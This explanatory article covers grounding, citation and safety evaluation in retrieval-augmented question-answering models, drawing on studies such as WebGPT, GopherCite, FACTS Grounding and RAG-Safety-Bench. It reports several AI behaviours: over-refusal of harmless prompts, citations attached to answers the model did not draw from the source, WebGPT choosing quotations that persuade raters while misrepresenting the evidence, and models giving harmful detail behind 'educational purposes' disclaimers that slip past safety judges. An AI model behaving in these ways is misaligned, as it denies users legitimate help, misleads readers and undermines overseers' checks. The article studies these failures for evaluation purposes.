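# Evidence grounding and the trade-off between safety and accuracy in question-answering models

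## What does it mean to ground an answer in evidence?

Grounding an answer means basing it on identified documents, so that a reader can check each claim against them. A language model does not do this by default. Training on a very large body of text leaves it with a lot of factual information in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, comes without sources and goes out of date. Where it has gaps, a model will often write something fluent but false.

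Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

Researchers use the word "safety" both for keeping a model from making claims its evidence does not support and for keeping it from helping people do harm. Achieving one does not guarantee the other, because a carefully sourced answer can still be dangerous.

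### One question, from query to cited answer

Suppose a hospital runs a RAG system over its drug leaflets, and a nurse types: "What is the largest daily dose of Sorvadine for an adult?" (The hospital and the drug are both invented.)

Before anyone asks anything, the software has cut the leaflets into short passages, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. A program called the retriever then turns every chunk into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When the nurse's question arrives, the retriever turns that into a list of numbers too, and ranks the chunks by how well their lists agree with it. In Lewis and colleagues' system the weight of a chunk $z$ for a question $x$ was

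$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^\top q(x)\right)$$

where $d(z)$ and $q(x)$ are the two lists, and their product is large when they point the same way. The best-ranked chunks, five or ten of them during training, went on to the model that writes the answer.

That calculation does not test whether a chunk contains the answer. A passage on how to store Sorvadine might rank high because it mentions the drug in every line. Researchers call a related but unhelpful passage like this a distractor. Newer systems use more elaborate ranking methods. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of a 2025 contest for RAG systems merged the rankings of two retrievers, each of which supplied 1,000 chunks. They then reordered the merged list with further models and kept the top 100.

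Next, the software combines the chosen chunks, the question and an instruction into a single prompt. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline when they should, uses a strict instruction. The model may answer only if the passages yield a complete answer, and it may not use "any external knowledge or prior training". It may apply common-sense inference and basic arithmetic only to what the passages contain. If the passages don't yield a complete answer, the model must return only a code for the reason.

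The model now answers that the largest daily dose for an adult is 60 mg and cites the dosage section of the leaflet. In the 2025 contest, answers were at most 400 words long, and each sentence had to include its own citations.

A question-answering model can still use its stored knowledge when it is given documents. In one test by Lewis and colleagues, their system correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. Some of those answers may have come from hints in the passages. But the researchers also gave the writing model the opening words "The Sun" without any documents, and it completed the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*. So a citation next to a sentence does not prove that the sentence came from the cited page.

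### Stored knowledge, RAG and search agents

Basic RAG searches once, using the user's own words as the query. This works for the nurse's question, but less well for one like "Which company is older, the maker of Sorvadine or the maker of its main rival?", because the system has to identify the companies before it can search for their founding dates.

A search agent is a model that decides whether to search, writes its own queries and may search several times before it answers. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one. The model writes its reasoning and, if it lacks a fact, writes a query between two special markers. The surrounding software detects the markers, pauses the model, runs the query and inserts the top three passages into the text. The model then continues writing, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer or reaches its limit on actions.

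Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions. It averaged 18.1 percent correct from stored knowledge alone, 30.4 percent with RAG, and 38.5 percent after training as a search agent. The agent averaged 43.1 percent when training started from the model's raw version, which had not been taught to follow instructions. Some of the agent's lead comes from the training itself, but probably not most of it, because similar training without a search engine reached only 27.1 percent. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, the agent scored 41.4 percent, while RAG, which looks up documents only once, scored 23.5 percent, slightly below the 25.0 percent the model scored with no documents.

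Commercial products of this type include OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research and Gemini Deep Research, according to *SearchArt* (2026). *AgentWeave* (2026) describes a design in which a lead model splits the question into parts, several other models search on those parts, and a final model merges the findings, resolves contradictions and adds the citations.

### Four properties of an answer

The answer the nurse receives can have four separate properties. It is correct if it is true of the world, supported if the supplied documents back every claim in it, complete if it covers what the question asked for, and harmless if it contains no help or content that a stated safety policy forbids.

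Support needs the most careful definition. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test that ordinary readers can apply. The cited passages, P, support a statement, s, if a reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s". In one of their examples, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, though the passage doesn't give his age. The test deliberately leaves out whether P is correct, because Rashkin and colleagues hold that the quality of a source needs its own assessment.

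Now let the true limit for Sorvadine be 60 mg a day, and vary what happens.

Suppose the retriever finds only the passages on storage and side effects, but the model still answers "60 mg" from stored knowledge. The answer is true but unsupported, and the nurse can't tell it from a lucky guess. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) criticizes tests that look only at final answers because they give the same mark to a model that used the supplied text and to one that ignored it and happened to be right.

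The retriever might instead find the dosage section, but the leaflet has a misprint and lists 80 mg. The model answers "80 mg" and cites the leaflet. This answer is supported but false, and checking it against the leaflet makes the nurse more confident in it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in GopherCite, a model that backs its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. GopherCite sometimes chose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and the paper concludes that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

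Suppose someone asks a hospital's question-answering system how much Sorvadine, slipped into a drink, would make a person pass out. The system's document collection includes a toxicology report, and the model quotes the right figure from it. The answer is correct, supported by the report and complete, but the hospital's safety policy would forbid it.

An answer can also be true and supported but incomplete. If the leaflet lists 60 mg for most adults but 30 mg for people with kidney disease, answering "60 mg" could hurt a patient with kidney disease. Long questions make this problem worse. Upadhyay and colleagues report that on the 22 questions from the 2025 contest whose answers NIST's assessors graded by hand, the best system fully conveyed 39 percent of the facts marked as vital.

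Real answers often mix supported and unsupported claims. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of models that answer questions for businesses, notes that a response can contain the expected value and surround it with unsupported claims. For example, a model might answer "60 mg, because more than that damages the liver" when no passage mentions the liver. By the usual definition, the whole answer is unsupported, because one unsupported claim is enough, even if it is true.

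### Kinds of declining

A model should sometimes decline to answer. Abstention is declining because the evidence, or the model's knowledge, is insufficient. If the nurse asks for a children's dose and the leaflets don't give one, the model should reply that the documents do not cover it. A safety refusal is declining because an answer could cause harm, as the model should do with the question about the drink. Over-refusal is declining a question that is harmless and answerable. This happens if the nurse asks how to treat a Sorvadine overdose and the model refuses because the question contains the word "overdose", even though the leaflet has a section on it.

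*XSTest* (2023) was an early test for over-refusal. It pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words with unsafe prompts. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives "kill a process", a routine request in computing, as an example of a safe prompt. Among 2023 models, one configuration of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts, and GPT-4 refused 6.4 percent. Retrieval can also cause over-refusal, because a harmless question can bring back a harmful page. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused harmless questions about twice as often when one harmful passage appeared between two benign ones.

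Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety look much alike on the surface. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built pairs of questions to show this. A model asked for the phone number of a person who does not exist should decline because there is nothing to know, but if it is asked in the same words for a real private individual's number, it should decline to protect that person's privacy. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which sorts refusals into a detailed scheme, abandoned mutually exclusive categories because a single reply sometimes gives both reasons.

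Researchers define "abstention" differently. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, Wen, Yao and colleagues use it for every refusal to answer, including refusals on grounds of harm. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from refusal on grounds of harm.

It is important to count abstentions for lack of evidence separately from refusals of harmful requests, because a single refusal rate does not show which questions a system declined. Suppose two systems each decline 20 questions out of 100. One declines the 20 that its documents cannot answer, while the other declines 20 easy, harmless questions and makes up answers to the 20 impossible ones. Developers who try to lower the overall rate may also remove refusals that they wanted to keep, since the two behaviours are not independent. Lim and colleagues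 found that suppressing a model's tendency to abstain also led it to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise have declined.

### How developers train and score these models

Fine-tuning on examples trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of prompts, each paired with the reply that the developers want. The training adjusts the model's parameters to make such replies more likely. To teach grounding, the examples pair a question and some documents with a well-cited answer. To teach abstention, researchers have taken questions that a model got wrong and replaced its answers with "I don't know". Wen and colleagues cite evidence that this can make the model decline questions that it should answer.

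In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The score, or reward, may come from a reward model or a fixed rule. Menick and colleagues used a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. Jin and colleagues used a fixed rule that rewarded their search agent only when its final answer matched the reference answer. This rule ignores whether the retrieved passages supported the answer and whether the answer could do harm, and it gives "I don't know" the same zero reward as a false answer.

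That rule is an instance of exact-match scoring, which counts an answer as right only if its wording matches a reference answer. Exact match is easy to run and applies the same standard to every answer, but it rejects good answers over trivial differences. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, graded 1,288 answers from eight models by hand and compared their grades with automatic scores. The correlation with exact match was only 0.22, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. One large model, Llama 3.1 70B, had no exact matches in that sample because of differences like "93.5%" where the reference had "93.5". Jin and colleagues used exact match for both training and testing. Their scores of 18.1 and 30.4 percent came from models that had not been trained to produce the expected wording, so they probably understate how often those models were right.

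An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. In Ho and colleagues' study, each judge read the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, then labelled the model's answer correct or incorrect. The best of three judges reached a correlation of 0.85 with the human grades, though judges did less well on some kinds of answer, such as job titles. This setup measures only agreement with the reference answer. Judging whether evidence supports an answer, or whether the answer is harmful, requires different instructions and different material to compare against.

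### Two trade-offs

Past some point, developers must choose between making a model answer more questions and making it err less often. When GopherCite answered every question in a set of factual ones, human raters found 80 percent of its answers both plausible and supported. When it declined the third of the questions it was least sure about, the figure for the rest rose to 90 percent. Out of 100 questions, that means about 60 good answers and 7 poor ones instead of 80 and 20, so the system avoided 13 poor answers but gave up 20 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a poor answer does, and a poor answer about a drug dose may do a great deal. This is "safety" in its first sense, avoiding claims that the evidence does not support.

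The other trade-off is between making full use of documents and still refusing to give harmful help. Developers want a model to use everything useful in the pages it retrieves, but when someone asks about the drink, those pages include the toxicology report. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that search agents that answer ordinary questions well are also more likely to produce harmful outputs.

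## How can one tell whether an answer is supported, and whether it is harmful?

Weighing either of these trade-offs requires counting the answers that go beyond their evidence and those that give harmful help. A grader identifies the first kind by comparing each answer with its source documents, and the second by comparing it with a written safety policy. People can do both, but large tests rely mostly on LLM judges, which make enough mistakes to shift the results by many percentage points.

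### From claim to passage

A grader checks whether an answer is supported by splitting it into claims and deciding whether the passages cited for each claim entail it. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must accept the claim too.

Splitting an answer into separate claims lets a grader check each one. In "60 mg, because more than that damages the liver", the grader can accept the dose and reject the reason. MiniCheck, a checking model described in *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025), splits an answer into "atomic facts" and scores each one against the documents. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ETRACER* that automatic splitting introduces errors and produces fragments that don't match the way people read, so they grade whole sentences instead.

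A distractor, such as the passage on storing Sorvadine, entails nothing about the dose. A passage can also contradict the claim, which is worse for the reader than not addressing it, though many scoring schemes label both cases "unsupported".

The usual standard for human raters is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), from Rashkin and colleagues. A passage P supports a statement s if "According to P, s" is true. The rater first checks that the statement is clear enough to judge. If the answer is "It is 60 mg", the rater has to fill in the drug and the patient from the question. The rater then checks whether the passage supports everything in the filled-in statement.

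Automatic graders are much worse than people at identifying the evidence for an answer. In a study by Chu and colleagues, trained annotators took 700 answers and marked which sentences in the source documents supported or contradicted each sentence of the answer. A standard entailment model, DeBERTa-v3, found only 34 percent of the supporting links in the test portion, but 74 percent after training on the researchers' own data. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, found 77 percent when its prompt included seven worked examples. Part of the difficulty is that support is often spread over several sentences, none of which is enough alone.

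### Citation recall and citation precision

Two numbers summarise the claim-by-claim verdicts. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences whose cited passages, taken together, fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations for which the sentence has full support and the cited passage either supports it alone or is needed to complete the support.

Suppose the hospital's system retrieves four passages. According to passage A, adults may take at most three tablets of Sorvadine a day. According to B, each tablet contains 20 mg. Passage C lists drowsiness as the most common side effect, and D is about storage below 25 °C. The model writes four sentences:

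| Sentence | Passages cited | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult can take up to 60 mg a day. | A, B | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The most common side effect is drowsiness. | C, D | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Higher doses damage the liver. | C | No | 0 of 1 |
| Store the tablets below 25 °C. | none | No | – |

Two of the four sentences are supported by their citations, so recall is 50 percent. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60 percent. A and B both count because they support the 60 mg limit only when taken together. The citation of D in the drowsiness sentence does not count because it adds no support. The storage sentence fails because it does not cite D, which would support it.

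Recall and precision are more informative together because a model can raise one while lowering the other. If the model cited all four passages after every sentence, recall would rise to 75 percent, since only the liver claim would still fail. But only 4 of the 16 citations would count, so precision would fall to 25 percent. Neither number measures completeness, so a model can still score perfectly on both by writing one easily supported sentence with one good citation.

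Papers also use "recall" and "precision" to describe how well an automatic grader finds the links that human annotators marked. The figures of 34, 74 and 77 percent above are recall in that sense.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a test from Google that gives no partial credit. Human writers produced its 1,719 prompts, each containing a document, a request about it, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and run up to 32,000. The writers avoided requests that call for mathematics or expert knowledge, so failures mostly come from poor use of the document.

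LLM judges then check each response against its document. Under one of the judging prompts, the judge labels every sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support (a greeting, for example), and quotes the excerpt that justifies the label. A response fails if it contains even one informative claim without support. The final score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the judges.

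Long answers are more likely to fail this rule. If every sentence had a 98 percent chance of being supported, independent of the others, a response of 10 sentences would pass 82 percent of the time and one of 20 sentences only 67 percent. A model could therefore raise its score by writing very little. To prevent this, the judges also fail any response that doesn't address the request, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user had asked for the main reasons that revenue fell. In the original test, this check lowered scores by 1 to 5 percent and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash out of first place.

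Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led the original leaderboard in January 2025 with 83.6 percent. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) later kept the prompts but replaced the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. With them, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9, GPT-5 with 69.6 and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1. The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17 percent. The change of judges could account for the drop from 83.6, so the drop doesn't show that models got worse.

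Grounding and stored knowledge are fairly separate abilities. On another part of the same suite, which tests factual recall without documents, OpenAI's o3 answered 57 percent of the questions correctly and Claude 4.5 Opus 31 percent. But on grounding, o3 scored 36 percent and Claude 62 percent.

How far can one trust the scores themselves? Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses, of which people had rated about four fifths as grounded. The precision and recall that they publish imply the following counts for the two judges they chose:

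| Judge | Ungrounded responses it passed | Grounded responses it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

Because most responses were grounded, a judge that labeled every response as grounded would have agreed with the human raters more often than either of these judges did. Cheng and colleagues therefore selected judges with a measure that gives equal weight to the grounded and ungrounded groups.

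If the same error rates held for every model, a model that made no unsupported claims would score only about 78 percent, barely above GPT-5.2. The rates may not hold, since the sample is small and newer models write differently. Even so, a score of 76 percent does not mean that 24 percent of responses contain an unsupported claim.

Judges are also biased towards their own outputs, which they rated 3.23 percent higher on average than those of other models in the original test. Averaging over judges from different companies reduces this bias but does not remove it. The current two judges come from Google and OpenAI, so neither shares a developer with Anthropic's or xAI's models. A bias of that size could reorder models that are a point or two apart, but it could not explain the 12-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

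### Correct citations and faithful citations

All these tests compare the text of an answer with the text of a passage. They can't show where the model got the claim. Suppose a model learned from its training data that adults may take 60 mg of Sorvadine a day. It writes "60 mg" from stored knowledge, then looks through the retrieved passages for one that fits and cites the dosage section. The citation is correct, because the section supports the claim. It is not faithful, because the model did not rely on the section. (Terminology varies: Jacovi and colleagues use "faithfulness" for support itself.)

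FACTS Grounding is open to this problem. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that models may have read many of its documents during training, since the documents come from the web. Models are instructed not to use outside knowledge, but a judge can detect it only when it goes beyond the document or conflicts with it.

A nurse who gets a correct answer and a correct citation may not care whether the model relied on the leaflet or on stored knowledge, but the difference matters when the evidence changes. If the manufacturer lowers the limit to 40 mg and the hospital updates the leaflet, a model that relies on the leaflet will answer "40 mg", while one that relies on stored knowledge may still answer "60 mg" and cite the dosage section, which now contradicts that answer.

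To separate the two cases, experimenters have to change the documents and see whether the answer changes. The simplest change is to remove them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, did this with 1,000 ordinary questions and five open models, although their purpose was to check that the models could use documents at all. The models answered between 4 and 10 percent of the questions correctly without documents, and 82 to 92 percent with an oracle document, one known to contain the answer. For most of the questions, then, the models must have taken the answer from the document.

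Removing the document gives a clear result only when the model then fails to answer correctly. If it still answers correctly, it may have used stored knowledge both times, or it may have used the passage when it was available. Editing the passage can settle such cases. For example, the experimenter changes 60 mg to 45 mg in the leaflet and asks again. If the model answers "45 mg", it followed the passage. If it repeats "60 mg" and still cites the leaflet, the claim came from a source other than the leaflet.

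Even this test can make a model look less faithful than it is with real documents. The model might rely on passages that look plausible but fall back on stored knowledge when an edit introduces an odd number. Small, believable edits reduce this problem, as do questions about invented entities, for which the model has no stored answer.

### What readers make of the evidence

Citations are meant to let people check answers, but people may check badly. Most interfaces show only the passages that support an answer. Chu and colleagues tested the effect of showing only these passages when others in the same documents contradict the answer.

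They recruited 30 people online, registered their hypotheses in advance, and gave every participant the same 15 tasks. Each task showed an answer beside its source documents, and participants decided whether to cite each sentence of the answer as it stood or leave it out. Of the 35 sentences, 15 had only supporting evidence. The other 20 also had contradicting evidence, so the right choice was to leave them out. Participants did a third of the tasks with plain documents, a third with supporting sentences highlighted in green when they clicked on a claim, and a third with contradicting sentences highlighted too, in red.

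| Display | Correct on contradicted sentences | Correct on uncontradicted sentences | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 27.9% | 73.0% | 114 s |
| Support only | 23.4% | 77.6% | 91 s |
| Support and contradiction | 51.9% | 85.8% | 117 s |

The researchers had chosen this as their main comparison in advance, and the rise from 23.4 to 51.9 percent was statistically significant (p = 0.003 after correction for multiple tests). The support-only display did 4.5 points worse than plain documents. Chu and colleagues suspect that green highlights make readers feel they have seen everything relevant, but with 30 participants the gap could easily be noise. Highlighting the support made readers faster but gave them no detectable help in catching contradictions.

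The highlights came from human annotators, so the study measures what a perfect highlighter would achieve. A real one would miss some conflicts, especially those that occur naturally in documents. Chu and colleagues found only 94 contradicting pairs of sentences in their original documents, compared with 4,565 supporting pairs, and had annotators write more than 3,000 extra contradictions. On the 24 natural contradicting pairs set aside for testing, their model caught 18, while no other system caught more than 10.

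The scoring was also strict. Any contradiction made "leave it out" the right choice, so a participant who noticed the conflict but reasonably judged the contradicting passage to be false still counted as wrong. This may explain some of the errors in all three conditions. It is still sobering that readers cited the sentence almost half the time even when the conflict was marked in red.

### Judging harm

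A grader checking for "safety" in its second sense, avoiding harmful help, compares the answer with a policy rather than a passage, and policies differ. Padhi and colleagues built Granite Guardian, a family of judge models from IBM that check for both harm and lack of support. To check for harm, the judge receives the conversation and a written definition of the risk and answers yes or no, so a new definition can change the verdict on the same text. Human labels similarly depend on how many votes an "unsafe" label requires. Three people labelled each training example, and Padhi and colleagues produced one set of labels that required two votes and another that required only one.

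Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured how much the choice of judge matters. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions, one without documents and three with different kinds of document. Three widely used safety judges graded all 6,920 responses. LlamaGuard, from Meta, gives a single verdict based on an industry list of hazards. ShieldGemma, from Google, scores a response against four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

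Raw agreement between two judges is a poor guide, because two judges that both call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags a response. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

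Suppose two judges each flag 20 of 100 responses, and 12 of those responses are flagged by both. They also agree that 72 responses are safe, so their observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.84. By chance they would both flag 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) and both pass 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8), so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.68. Kappa is then 0.16 divided by 0.32, or 0.5. Although the judges agree on 84 percent of all responses, they disagree on 16 of the 28 that at least one of them flagged.

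In RAG-Safety-Bench, the kappa between LlamaGuard and WildGuard was 0.66, while the two pairs that include ShieldGemma had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. Together with the judges' flag rates, these values imply that LlamaGuard and WildGuard both flagged a little over half of the responses that either of them flagged. For each pair with ShieldGemma, the share was about two fifths. Agreement was higher when Indira Saravanan and Fraser had an LLM judge decide whether responses matched a reference answer, with kappas of 0.90 and 0.92 against two human annotators. A reference answer gives every grader the same target, whereas the three safety judges apply different policies.

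The disagreement follows the subject of the question. The table gives the percentage of responses that each judge flagged as unsafe, over all models and conditions:

| Subject | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Assault and battery | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Biological weapons | 4.0 | 17.0 | 21.0 |
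| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Terrorism | 14.2 | 29.2 | 18.5 |
| Hate speech | 15.5 | 16.5 | 25.0 |
| All subjects | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

ShieldGemma almost never flagged fraud or financial crime, probably because none of its four policies covers them. LlamaGuard flagged far fewer responses on assault and biological weapons than the other two, though the benchmark has only five questions on biological weapons. WildGuard flagged the most hate speech but fell well below ShieldGemma on chemical weapons and terrorism. Without human verdicts on the same responses, a low rate could mean that one judge missed harm or that the others raised false alarms. For fraud, it is much more likely that ShieldGemma missed harm, since the other two judges independently flagged about 15 percent of responses.

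Indira Saravanan and Fraser call a response unsafe when at least two of the three judges flag it. This protects against one oversensitive judge, but on fraud, where ShieldGemma hardly ever flags a response, the other two must almost always agree. The vote also misses any harm that most of the judges miss. Reading responses by hand, the researchers found some accurate answers to harmful questions that the majority hadn't flagged but probably should have. Many of these described historical events or nonviolent crimes. Others said the information was for educational purposes only and then gave it.

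### Absolute rates and comparisons

An absolute rate of harm is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used. On the same 6,920 responses, the overall rate was about 40 percent higher when WildGuard was the judge than when LlamaGuard was. A developer could therefore publish a lower rate by changing the judge without changing the model.

Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves. Suppose 40 percent of answers are harmful in one condition and 20 percent in another, and a judge catches 70 percent of the harmful ones with no false alarms. It will report 28 and 14 percent. Both figures are too low and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 14, but the first rate is still twice the second. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that the three judges generally agreed on the trends across models and conditions, even where the levels they reported differed. Judges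 that check whether answers are supported show much the same pattern. On the public prompts of the original FACTS test, o1-preview scored 69 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge and 50 percent with GPT-4o, yet all three of the test's judges ranked it last or second to last of nine models.

This works only if a judge makes the same kinds of error in both conditions. RAG-Safety-Bench uses the same questions throughout, so differences in topic can't distort the comparison. If one study asked mostly about fraud and another mostly about weapons, ShieldGemma would make the first system look nearly harmless whatever it wrote. But documents can also change the tone of an answer. A model that draws on an encyclopedia article may give the same dangerous detail in the tone of a history lesson, and the judges tended to rate such answers as safe. The measured difference between answering with and without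 documents would then be too small.

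## How were models first trained to show their evidence?

Between December 2021 and September 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind described three systems they had trained to support answers with quotations from the web. People graded the answers, a job that LLM judges now mostly do in large tests. The first two systems, WebGPT and GopherCite, addressed safety only in the sense of avoiding unsupported claims. The third, Sparrow, also had rules against harmful answers.

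### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives a written summary containing the question, the text of the current page and a few other details. It must reply with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling, or quoting an extract. When it quotes, the software saves the extract with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ends when the model issues a stop command or reaches a limit on actions or on the total length of its quotations. The model then writes its answer using only the question and the saved extracts. It can also skip the answer by marking the question as nonsense or controversial.

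GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so people used the same browser to answer questions, and the researchers trained the model to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations. Imitation alone was unlikely to take it far beyond the people it copied. Raters therefore compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, each with its quotations, and chose the better answer in each pair. From most of these choices the researchers trained a reward model, which gives an answer a score $r$ such that

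$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73 percent of the time.

The best version of WebGPT made 64 attempts at each question and returned the answer that a reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the imitation-only model 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a version trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Combining the two methods was little better than picking the best of 64 alone. Picking from many attempts may work better because the system can visit many more websites and evaluate afterwards which visits were useful.

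The model was trained to collect quotations mainly to help the raters. Without a source, a rater judging whether "60 mg" is the right limit for Sorvadine must research the drug herself, and two raters may research it differently. If she has the dosage section, she only has to decide whether it supports the answer. Nakano and colleagues argue that this makes the ratings more accurate and consistent, so the model learns more from the same number of ratings.

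Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations, since Reddit answers seldom have any, and gave new raters only minimal instructions. Those raters had no sources to check, so the 69 percent figure is weak evidence about accuracy. The 56 percent figure is more informative because both sets of answers included references and the raters had detailed criteria.

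The researchers also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer falsely because of common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75 percent of the time, but both true and informative only 54 percent of the time, because the test counts "I have no comment" as true but uninformative. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49 percent of the questions when its prompt encouraged it to be helpful, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer and still scored higher on both measures. WebGPT sometimes relied on very poor sources. For example, it answered a question about dreams and wishes by saying that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

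Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their method, which rewards a model for convincing raters, encourages it to pick quotations that raters will find convincing, even if those quotations misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in a question. They also warned that citations make answers look more authoritative, so people may rely on those answers too much.

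### GopherCite

Menick and colleagues built DeepMind's GopherCite on a model with 280 billion parameters. The software sends the user's question to Google unchanged and shows the model long extracts from the results, so the model does not browse. The model then writes a claim, the title of a document, and a quotation from that document, in a fixed format. While the model is writing the quotation, the software allows only text that appears in the document, which prevents invented quotations but not false claims.

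The format puts the claim before the quotation. For a question $q$ and documents $c$, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(\text{answer}, \text{evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c) \cdot P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

The model thus settles on an answer and then finds a quotation to go with it. The documents are in its context throughout, so the answer may well come from them, but the training does not require this. Menick and colleagues state that they made no attempt to guarantee that the quotation is the reason for the claim. They trained the model to give correct citations, in the sense used earlier, and left faithful citations to other work.

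No good collection of answers with quotations existed, so the researchers prompted a model not yet trained for the task with a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of candidates. People picked out the good ones, and about 5,000 of these became the first training set. Raters then compared pairs of answers. They marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. The researchers trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs. Both the raters and the reward model were given the quotation without the rest of the page, so neither could detect when the next paragraph retracted the claim.

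As with WebGPT, much of the improvement came from generating many answers and keeping the best. On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, the fine-tuned model's first answer was both plausible and supported 50 percent of the time. Picking the best of 64 answers raised this to the 80 percent already mentioned. Human annotators' reference answers reached 83.5 percent, but 115 questions are too few to tell whether they were better than the model's. On 121 questions from ELI5, which call for explanations, the best version of the model reached 67 percent.

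GopherCite always produces an answer, which the software then replaces with "I don't know" if its reward score falls below a threshold. The reward score was a better guide to which answers to drop than the probability the model assigned to its own text. When the system declined the third of the ELI5 questions whose answers scored lowest, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 67 to 80 percent. Out of 100 questions, this removed about 14 good answers and about 20 poor ones. The trade-off was worse on the factual questions, where declining removed 20 good answers and 13 poor ones, probably because there were fewer poor answers to remove.

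GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA. Raters found 59 percent of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22 percent true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted an article about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

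| Model on TruthfulQA | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, without documents | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Quotations barely improved the answers to these questions. GopherCite gave about as many true and informative answers as the model it came from, and fewer of the evasive answers that count as true. Menick and colleagues blame the task as well as the model. There may be no web page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote a source would have nothing to support the true answer, but could quote the drink's slogan to support the false one.

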